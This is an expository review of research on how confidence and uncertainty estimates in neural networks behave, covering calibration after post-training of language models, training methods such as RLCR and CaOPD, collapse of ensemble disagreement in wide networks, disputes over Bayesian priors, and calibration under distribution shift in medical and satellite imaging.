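Post-training can evidently improve calibration as well as damage it. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of post-training. R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had a quarter of V3's expected calibration error (ECE). Across all the models, ECE averaged 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models, even though the researchers asked the chat models to reason step by step too.

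The Llama pair comes closer to testing the effect of size, and its results give the critics some support. The 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one, but its confidence rose by more than its accuracy, so its ECE was higher. But on two sets of easier questions, about science and reading passages, every model except the 8-billion-parameter Llama was underconfident. A larger model that is more confident on all questions will look worse calibrated on hard ones and may look better calibrated on easy ones.

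*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (October 2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on seven kinds of multiple-choice task and concluded that the results "do not establish a general advantage for larger models". It also found that scoring a model on a small set of labelled examples is a practical substitute for asking the model how good it is. For every model tested, this estimate of accuracy improved as the set grew.

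### Rewarding honest confidence

If post-training causes much of the problem, changing what it rewards should help. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores the stated confidence. A method called RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ the stated confidence, the reward is

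$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $c$, its expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gets 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence, and −0.40 if it states 100%. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still gains by answering correctly more often.

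In practice, the method has not made models' confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

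They trace this to the way reinforcement learning explores. A model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state. In the three models they examined before training, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values. A value that the model almost never states gets almost no push, however well it would fit the question.

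Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a question the model solves 60% of the time, a right response gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then balance the examples so that every level of confidence appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this first stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

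CaOPD, the method proposed in *The Illusion of Certainty*, changes distillation instead. It samples several answers to each question from the student, without showing it the solution, and computes how often they are right. Eight samples per question were enough. This success rate replaces the stated confidence in both the student's text and the teacher's extra information, while the rest of the teacher's help stays the same. The student still learns how to solve problems from a teacher that has the solution, but it learns how confident to be from its own success rate.

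The researchers compared it with other ways of training Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Science accuracy | Science ECE | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 74.5% | 0.169 | 65.7% | 0.304 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 61.9% | 0.175 |
| Distillation | 80.6% | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.298 |
| CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.141 | 70.9% | 0.133 |

In this test, RLCR's better calibration came with a drop in accuracy of almost nine percentage points on science questions and about four on tool use. The reward formula may be one reason. Raising $p$ by a small amount raises $p^2$ by $2p$ times as much, so the incentive to improve is weak on questions the model rarely gets right. But a competing method's developers ran this comparison, and the size of the drop may depend on how carefully they tuned RLCR.

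CaOPD avoided the loss of accuracy but improved calibration only slightly on the science questions. Training with it also left a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model overconfident by 23 percentage points on science questions. The method needs extra computing power during training, and its main form needs a program that can check answers. Without one, it has to estimate the success rate from agreement between answers.

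All of these methods need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and such questions are becoming scarce as models improve. In Wang and colleagues' data, 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1 before balancing, because the model's sampled responses to many questions were all correct or all incorrect. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Frontier models' accuracy on it rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

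## Ensembles and Bayesian estimates as networks grow

Researchers use the disagreement among an ensemble's members to measure epistemic uncertainty. In several experiments, this disagreement shrinks as the networks grow, sometimes almost to nothing, but that does not always make the ensemble worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

### Measuring disagreement

Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks answer a yes-or-no question, and one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the disagreement is 0.37 nats. If both networks gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

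Now take four networks that say 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and group them into two pairs, each with one 0.9 and one 0.1. Both pairs average to 0.5, so the disagreement between the pairs is zero, even though the four networks contradict one another as strongly as before. Disagreement obeys a simple sum:

$$\text{total} = \text{between groups} + \text{average within groups}$$

Here the total is still 0.37 nats, but all of it lies within the pairs. Anyone who sees only the pairs' averages will conclude that there is no epistemic uncertainty.

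### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse and proves that the disagreement between groups approaches zero as the groups grow. The average prediction of a large group approaches the average over every network the training procedure could have produced. That average is the same for all groups, so their predictions converge. If each network is equally likely to predict a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the disagreement between groups of $M$ networks is roughly $0.32/M$ nats, which is 0.03 for groups of ten and 0.003 for groups of a hundred.

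To test this on real networks, Kirsch took 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. (A figure caption calls them ResNet-50s, but the text describes a smaller design, Wide-ResNet-28-1.) Kirsch divided these networks into larger and larger groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which none had trained on. Disagreement between the groups fell as the groups grew, and it became slightly less useful for telling house numbers from ordinary test photographs.

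Part of that fall has a simpler cause, which is that a small number of groups understates the spread. On average, two groups capture only about half of it, while 24 capture 96%. But the limit argument doesn't depend on the number of groups. Kirsch also found the effect in random forests, which average many decision trees, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

### Wider networks

More speculatively, Kirsch suggests that a single wide network is already a kind of ensemble, and calls this implicit ensembling. Each layer adds up signals from many units, much as an ensemble averages its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members should disagree less as the networks get wider.

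To see whether disagreement does shrink, Kirsch repeated an experiment from *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024). Kirsch trained ten networks at each width, all with two hidden layers, to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and then also showed them pictures of clothing. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random picture of clothing causes more disagreement than a random digit.

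| Width | Parameters per network | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 53,000 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 235,000 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 3.7 million | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 40 million | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The training data stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, so this is close to a fair test of size. Disagreement fell sharply as the networks widened, but it became a slightly better sign of unfamiliar images because it fell faster on the familiar digits than on the unfamiliar clothing. Clothing caused nearly six times as much disagreement as digits in the narrowest networks and more than eleven times as much in the widest.

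The wide networks are therefore slightly better for people who rank images by disagreement and check the highest. But if people set an alarm threshold for the narrow networks and kept it for the wide ones, it would probably miss more of the clothing. Engineers can avoid that by choosing a new threshold for each ensemble. In this experiment they could also ignore disagreement, because the entropy of the averaged prediction detected clothing slightly better than disagreement did at every width.

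### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch started from one digit classifier at 64 times the base width and searched for ten masks, each keeping some of the network's weights and removing the rest. The search rewarded masks that differed from one another and gave low error on the training digits. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed with one another almost as much as ten separately trained full-width networks did.

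This result is weaker evidence for implicit ensembling than it may seem, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible sub-networks and the search selected for ones that differed from each other. Finding them doesn't show that the original network was averaging them. Kirsch also compared the entropy of the extracted ensemble's predictions with that of the single network it came from, and the ensemble was worse at detecting clothing.

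Kirsch used another method to extract ensembles from large pretrained image classifiers. These classifiers usually average the evidence from all parts of a picture before classifying it, but Kirsch removed that step and treated each part as a separate vote. With the ResNet-type models, disagreement among the votes was a better guide to accuracy than the original model's entropy, but calibration error got worse, and temperature scaling removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling causes the collapse in wide networks.

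### The limit of infinite width

Kirsch also connects the collapse to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how extremely wide networks learn, but calls the connection speculative. Kirsch writes that infinitely wide networks all arrive at the same function whatever their random starting point, so an ensemble of them would have no disagreement left. This is true only under an extra condition. In the standard version of the theory, an infinitely wide network trained to zero squared error predicts

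$$f(x) = m(x) + \Bigl[f_0(x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\, f_0(x_i)\Bigr].$$

Here $m(x)$ depends only on the architecture and the training data, $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, the $x_i$ are the training inputs, and the weights $w_i(x)$ are the same for every network. The bracket is zero at each training input but usually not elsewhere, so the networks all agree on the training data but can disagree on new inputs, unless they all start from the same function. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* treats infinitely wide networks as random functions and points out that an ordinary ensemble of them does not match any Bayesian posterior over such functions.

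The formula also shows a problem with using disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Doubling the starting function $f_0$ doubles the bracket, so the networks disagree more without any change in what they have learned about the world. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a similar argument with theorems about two extreme cases. When training fully determines the network, disagreement is lower than the true epistemic uncertainty. When training leaves the network undetermined, as when it fits a fixed dataset perfectly, disagreement is noise left over from the random start, and its size is set by a training setting.

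Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process as networks widen. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and this one remains uncertain where the data leave several functions plausible. Width alone therefore gives no Bayesian reason for epistemic uncertainty to vanish.

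However, exact inference takes too much computation for large networks, and faster approximations can be very inaccurate. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez studied a popular approximation that treats every weight as independent of the others in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021). In a network with one hidden layer, the approximation's average prediction goes to zero as the layer widens, regardless of the training data. The increase in size causes a failure in the approximation, not in the network itself.

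### When data are scarce

Epistemic uncertainty should be high when a network has seen little data, but Fellaji and Pennerath found that it can be low. They trained ensembles of ten 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Above about a thousand images, more data reduced disagreement among the networks. Below that, the networks disagreed less when they had fewer images, and their disagreement hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

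Fellaji and Pennerath then varied network size and the amount of data together, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. They tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation because it switches off random units in one network and treats its repeated predictions as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, both methods produced low uncertainty estimates for large networks with little data, where the researchers had expected a peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. It could not be detected from accuracy, because larger networks were somewhat more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data.

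Inside the hole, house numbers caused less disagreement than the test photographs, so using disagreement to detect them was worse than guessing. This supports the critics more than Kirsch's experiment on digits does. But detection was also worse than guessing for small networks with plenty of data, and it worked well for large networks with plenty of data. The problem therefore depends on the combination of network size and amount of data. Fellaji and Pennerath had also expected uncertainty to rise with the number of parameters, because more parameters offer more ways to fit the same data. The existence of a wide-network limit suggests that uncertainty should eventually level off instead, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty would fall.

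### A limit in the formula

Part of the apparent collapse may come from the disagreement formula itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an ensemble is small and its networks are confident, the formula can attribute only a small share of the total uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an ensemble's average probability for "yes" is 99.5%. With two members, the greatest possible disagreement arises when one says 100% and the other 99%. Disagreement then makes up only 11% of the total uncertainty, and the formula assigns the rest to noise in the data. With ten members, nine can say 100% and one 95%, and the share rises to 37%. For $N$ members, this restriction applies only where their average entropy is below $\ln(2)/N$, so it weakens as the ensemble grows. (Christensen and colleagues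 prove the exact boundary for two classes and rely on simulations for more.)

Larger networks tend to be more confident, which moves them into the restricted region. In ensembles of EfficientNets ranging from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% as the networks grew. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved, as in Kirsch's experiment on digits. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the formula is the only cause, and it can't explain the hole, where the networks disagreed less about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones.

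### How disagreement scales

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, looked for regular patterns in uncertainty across many networks and methods. In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. In neural networks it usually followed a power law, $N^{\gamma}$, but the exponent varied with the architecture and training method. Under one training method, which favours weights that can change slightly with little effect, uncertainty rose with more data. Rosso and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty usually remains large enough to matter even with a lot of data.

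Their results on network size are less consistent. In ResNets with 12 million to 60 million parameters, epistemic uncertainty rose with size under a variational Bayesian method called IVON but did not rise under Monte Carlo dropout. In Vision Transformers with dropout, it fell slowly. The power-law exponents were all smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so making a network ten times larger would reduce its measured uncertainty by at most 37%. Since the direction of the trend depends on the method, we can't treat these measurements as direct measures of the gaps in what a network has learned.

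Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that such studies measure only part of epistemic uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble is too small to learn some pattern in language, they will all make the same mistake and won't disagree about it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the two parts by comparing losses:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

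Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The visible part is the ensemble's gain from its members' disagreement, and the invisible part is the error they share.

Across 72 comparisons of public language models, the visible loss, which is the part that disagreement reveals, shrank slowly with size. In one family whose members differed only in their random starting points, models ten times larger would have 31% less visible loss but 42% less invisible loss. Disagreement therefore shrinks but reveals a growing share of what the models don't know, which is nearly the opposite of a collapse. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows $E$, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate a range for it.

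They also found that networks which share the early part of their training disagree less, by a predictable amount. To save compute, developers often build ensembles this way, by fine-tuning one large model several times. The members of such an ensemble can disagree little because of their shared training, whatever their size.

### Several medium networks or one large one

Developers can put a fixed number of parameters into one large network or divide them among several smaller ones. In 2020, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues compared these options in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, using two image classifier designs, VGG and WideResNet. They tuned the regularisation for each network size and corrected every model's temperature, so that general overconfidence could not decide the result.

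An ensemble of several medium-sized networks often had a lower loss than one large network with the same total number of parameters. For VGG on CIFAR-100, splitting the parameters among several networks gave the lowest loss at every total size tested, from one eighth to four times the size of the usual network. The ensembles were also more accurate. Training and running a few smaller networks took only moderately longer than training and running the large one.

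A formula from the same paper shows what the gain depends on. Suppose that, for a given picture, networks trained from different random starts give the right answer an average probability of $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected loss of an ensemble of $n$ networks is then approximately

$$-\ln \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 n}.$$

The second term is the loss that adding more members can still remove. If larger networks differ less from one another, $\sigma^2$ is smaller and ensembling helps less. Lobacheva and colleagues found smaller gains for the largest WideResNets. They suspect these networks needed more regularisation, but also mention lower diversity as a possible cause.

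This is compatible with the finding that ensembles of larger language models reveal a growing share of their errors, because the gain from an ensemble can shrink while the remaining error shrinks faster.

### Collapse in networks of ordinary size

Ensemble members can also agree too much when the networks are not especially large. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. In image classification, earlier studies found that an ensemble gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. On graph classification tasks the gain was below 1%, and on tasks that predict a number it was typically about 5%. Most of that came from slightly better predictions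 rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

In predicting traffic speeds, an ensemble of five networks had an average loss of 2.39, hardly better than the 2.51 of a single network. A rule that gave every road the same prediction and uncertainty scored 1.37. A Gaussian process designed for road maps scored 0.98, so the data allowed useful uncertainty estimates.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth their predictions across neighbouring points. All members fit the labelled points, so they agree there. If their predictions also change little from one point to the next, they have little room to disagree in between. When the members fit the labels exactly, their total variance across the graph is at most

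$$\frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the average variation between neighbours in the networks' predictions, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least variation that can fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the unlabelled points are better connected to the labelled ones. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The members made nearly the same predictions but had learned different weights, since averaging those weights into one network generally gave a worse network.

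### The dispute over priors

Bayesian neural networks need a prior, a distribution that describes which networks are plausible before any data arrive. Researchers often use a simple bell curve for each weight. Gelada and Buckman argue in a blog post that such a prior cannot produce useful uncertainty estimates.

Suppose $f^*$ is the true rule for labelling pictures, and $f_\theta$ is a network that labels the training set $D$ correctly but gets many other pictures wrong. Such networks exist, because experiments have shown that large networks can fit even deliberately corrupted labels. Both functions fit $D$ perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged:

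$$\frac{q(f^* \mid D)}{q(f_\theta \mid D)} = \frac{q(f^*)}{q(f_\theta)}$$

If the prior $q$ gives the two equal probability, so does the posterior, and more data of the same kind will not help as long as such an $f_\theta$ fits them too. The prior therefore has to give more probability to functions that generalise. Gelada and Buckman suspect that bell-curve priors don't. Training moves the weights only slightly, whether the labels are right or corrupted, so good and bad networks lie close together and a smooth prior gives them similar probability. They accept that Bayesian networks often give reasonable uncertainties in practice, but suggest this may be because the approximations are far from the true posterior. They label this part of their argument speculation.

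The objection is relevant to size because a more flexible network can fit more bad functions along with the good ones. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replies that a network's ability to fit random labels shows which functions it can represent, but not which are more likely. A vague prior over weights isn't a vague prior over functions, because the architecture makes some functions far more likely than others. Gaussian processes can also fit pure noise, yet they assign higher probability to smooth, structured functions. Wilson adds that good solutions tend to lie in broad regions of weight space, which count for more in a Bayesian average because they occupy more volume.

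The argument about volume answers the weakest step in the objection. Even if two individual weight settings have the same prior probability, the functions that generalise can occupy a million times as much weight space as those that don't, which makes them a million times as probable under the posterior. Skalse's explanation of why networks generalise would support Wilson, because it holds that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions. But Gelada and Buckman are right that this difference in volume has to be shown for each kind of network, and Wilson argues for it in his note without measuring it.

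Wilson also disputes that collapse is always a fault. Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* treats an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average. With enough data, a Bayesian should become nearly certain, so the ensemble's members should agree. This defence holds for large networks with plenty of data, but not for the epistemic uncertainty hole, where data were scarce.

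Later work gives each side some support. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* examined the weights of networks after ordinary training and found patterns that the standard bell-curve priors leave out, such as strong correlations between neighbouring weights in image filters. Priors that included these patterns improved performance on several image datasets, which suggests that the usual priors are poor but better ones are possible. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists designing a suitable prior among the difficulties holding these methods back.

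## Confidence on data unlike the training data

Critics say that large networks' confidence is most misleading on unfamiliar data. Part of this problem is unrelated to size, because no method can guarantee calibrated confidence when there is no limit on how new data may differ from the training data.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia from X-rays. For simplicity, assume each X-ray either shows a shadow or doesn't. One patient in ten has pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. Shadows then appear on 18% of all X-rays, and half of these X-rays are from patients with pneumonia. A calibrated network therefore reports 50% confidence that the patient has pneumonia when an X-ray shows a shadow.

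A second hospital installs the network and finds shadows on 42% of its X-rays. There are at least two possible explanations. The second hospital may see more patients with shadows, while a shadow still means a 50% chance of pneumonia. Or pneumonia may be more common there. If 40% of its patients have the disease, and shadows appear in ill and healthy patients as often as before, 42% of the X-rays will also show shadows, but 36 of every 42 patients with shadows will have pneumonia, a chance of about 86%.

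| | X-rays with a shadow | Chance of pneumonia given a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 18% | 50% |
| Second hospital, more shadows | 42% | 50% |
| Second hospital, more pneumonia | 42% | 86% |

The network has the same training data and receives the same X-rays in both cases, so it reports the same confidence. No number is right in both cases, and the safest choice, 68%, is wrong by 18 percentage points either way. If the second hospital's machine might also leave smudges that look like shadows, the true chance could be almost anything.

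Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without assumptions that determine how the new labels depend on the new inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and unlimited unlabelled new inputs. The proof doesn't involve the number of parameters, so changing a network's size doesn't avoid the problem. More training data can help, but only by making the training data more like the new data.

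### Inputs, class frequencies and the relation between them

Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each label given the input doesn't, as when the second hospital just sees more shadows. In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, as when pneumonia becomes more common. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as it would if the machine left smudges.

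Label shift has a simple correction, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

In the example, pneumonia is four times as common as before and its absence two thirds as common, so the even odds of pneumonia given a shadow become 4 to 2/3, or 6 to 1, which is the 86% in the table. Unlabelled X-rays are enough to estimate the new class frequencies, because under this assumption only a pneumonia rate of 40% would produce shadows on 42% of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, combine the correction with binning, so that it is valid even if the network's original probabilities are wrong. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) gives a method for estimating how miscalibrated a model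 has become on new, unlabelled data, provided that no new classes have appeared.

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not what each input means. It can still make a calibrated network overconfident, because the network may be calibrated only on average across different kinds of input. Suppose it reports 70% confidence for two equally common kinds of picture, and is right on 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Its calibration is perfect, but if only the second kind remains, it is overconfident by 20 points. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses artificial data to show that correcting a classifier's confidence on examples like its training data can give a different result from correcting it with labels from the new data.

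The wrong correction can make a model's confidence less accurate. If the second hospital's X-rays have more shadows, but a shadow is as likely to indicate disease as before, the correction for label shift changes an accurate confidence of 50% to 86%. Unlabelled X-rays are not enough to determine which correction is right.

Some methods still work well on many of the shifts that occur in practice. To estimate accuracy on new data, Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it matches the model's accuracy on them. If a model is 80% accurate on familiar pictures and 80% of them have confidence above 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If 60% of new pictures exceed it, the method predicts 60% accuracy. In tests on damaged pictures, new collections of pictures and new populations, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier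 methods. The method depends on confidence falling as accuracy does, and Garg and colleagues stress that it must fail on some shifts.

### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how reliable confidence remains when data differ from the training data. They tested ordinary networks, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. The tasks covered images, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements. For the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the advertisements, they replaced some of the recorded features with random ones.

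Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse with every method as the test data became less like the training data. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar and slightly distorted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably under stronger distortion. On the shifted advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles were the best method on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

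An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size explained its advantage. They doubled the number of filters in single image classifiers, which roughly quadruples the parameters in most layers. Under medium or strong distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the narrower ones. This counts against the idea that size alone makes confidence robust, but it isn't evidence that size makes confidence less trustworthy. The networks were small by present standards, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.

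Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks on inputs that belonged to none of the classes they had learned. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown pictures of letters. An approximate Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference did much better on this test, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet and on text.

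### When two errors cancel out

Some newer image classifiers seem to reverse the 2019 result, because their calibration error falls as pictures get worse. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut these errors to 0.016 and 0.021. Both models have slightly under 90 million parameters, so size can't explain why ConvNeXt was so much less confident.

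Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on pictures with 19 kinds of damage. ECE rose with the severity of the damage in the older models and fell in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the originals for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

The improvement comes from the shift in data offsetting the model's underconfidence, as in the EfficientNet family that Minderer and colleagues tested. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at nearly every level, its average confidence on ordinary pictures was about 77%, compared with an accuracy of 86%. If damage to the pictures lowers its accuracy by 16 points, to 70%, but its confidence by only 9 points, to 68%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though confidence has fallen too little. If its confidence had fully reflected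 the added difficulty, it would have fallen by 16 points and the gap would have stayed at 9.

Recalibration removes this accidental protection. If engineers first raise the model's confidence on ordinary pictures to 86%, the same 9-point drop leaves it at 77% on the damaged ones, which is 7 points too high. Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest. Recalibration also worsened ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

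Cancellation explains only part of the newer models' advantage, however. Shift pushed every model towards overconfidence, but the newer ones less so. After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts. Their confidence seems to respond better to damaged pictures, though the advantage is smaller than it appears from the uncorrected ECE.

The advantage also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two of the older designs on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, then damaged the test pictures. This time ECE rose with the error rate in all four. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from the designs, but they did not train matched models to test this.

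### Size against pretraining

Roschewitz and colleagues used realistic shifts in the data rather than artificial damage. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Four were medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different hospitals, photographs of the retina, and tissue samples that laboratories had stained differently. The others included wildlife photographs from new locations and a task with photographs for training and test pictures that included drawings and paintings.

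Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. This supports the critics, although the six designs ranged from small convolutional networks to a Vision Transformer, so architecture varied along with size. Roschewitz and colleagues also compared two Vision Transformers of the same size, one trained from scratch and the other fine-tuned after general pretraining on a large collection of images. The pretrained one was better calibrated, which they attribute to pretraining and not to size.

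Differences in training data may reconcile these results with earlier ones. Minderer and colleagues had found that larger classifiers' confidence was usually more reliable on damaged pictures, but many of their models were extensively pretrained. The networks that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from scratch had much less training data, fewer than 40,000 pictures in one task. The memorisation that Carrell and colleagues linked to overconfidence on familiar data would explain both findings, but nobody has yet varied size and pretraining independently and tested the models on realistic shifts in the data.

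Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve calibration under shift. They added pictures of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the labelled examples used for temperature scaling, about one picture for every ten examples, and set the target for these pictures to equal probability for every class. On average, this improved calibration on the shifted data, even in medical tasks unrelated to textures.

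The method helps for much the same reason that ConvNeXt's underconfidence does. It applies a single temperature to every picture, so it cannot detect unfamiliar ones. The textures tend to raise that temperature, which lowers confidence on all pictures. This helps where the network would otherwise be overconfident but often hurts on familiar data, where Roschewitz and colleagues found higher calibration error in several tasks. Training methods that discourage extreme confidence often had the same drawback.

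Ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted data when applied to each network before averaging, and better on familiar data when applied to the averaged prediction. Averaging usually lowers confidence because the networks' top predictions differ, so averaging after scaling probably lowers it further, which helps on shifted data. Adding the texture pictures often made ensembles worse, which fits this explanation because their confidence would then be too low.

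### Satellite images under cloud

A model that is slightly underconfident on familiar data can still become overconfident when the data change severely. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

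On clear images the two main groups were almost equally accurate (about 84%) and equally well calibrated. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, made no useful difference:

| Pretraining | ECE, clear images | ECE, medium cloud | ECE, medium cloud after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
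| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling failed here because the temperature was fitted on clear images, where the classifiers were already well calibrated, so it changed their confidence little. A much higher temperature would have helped under cloud, but the clear images gave no evidence that it was needed.

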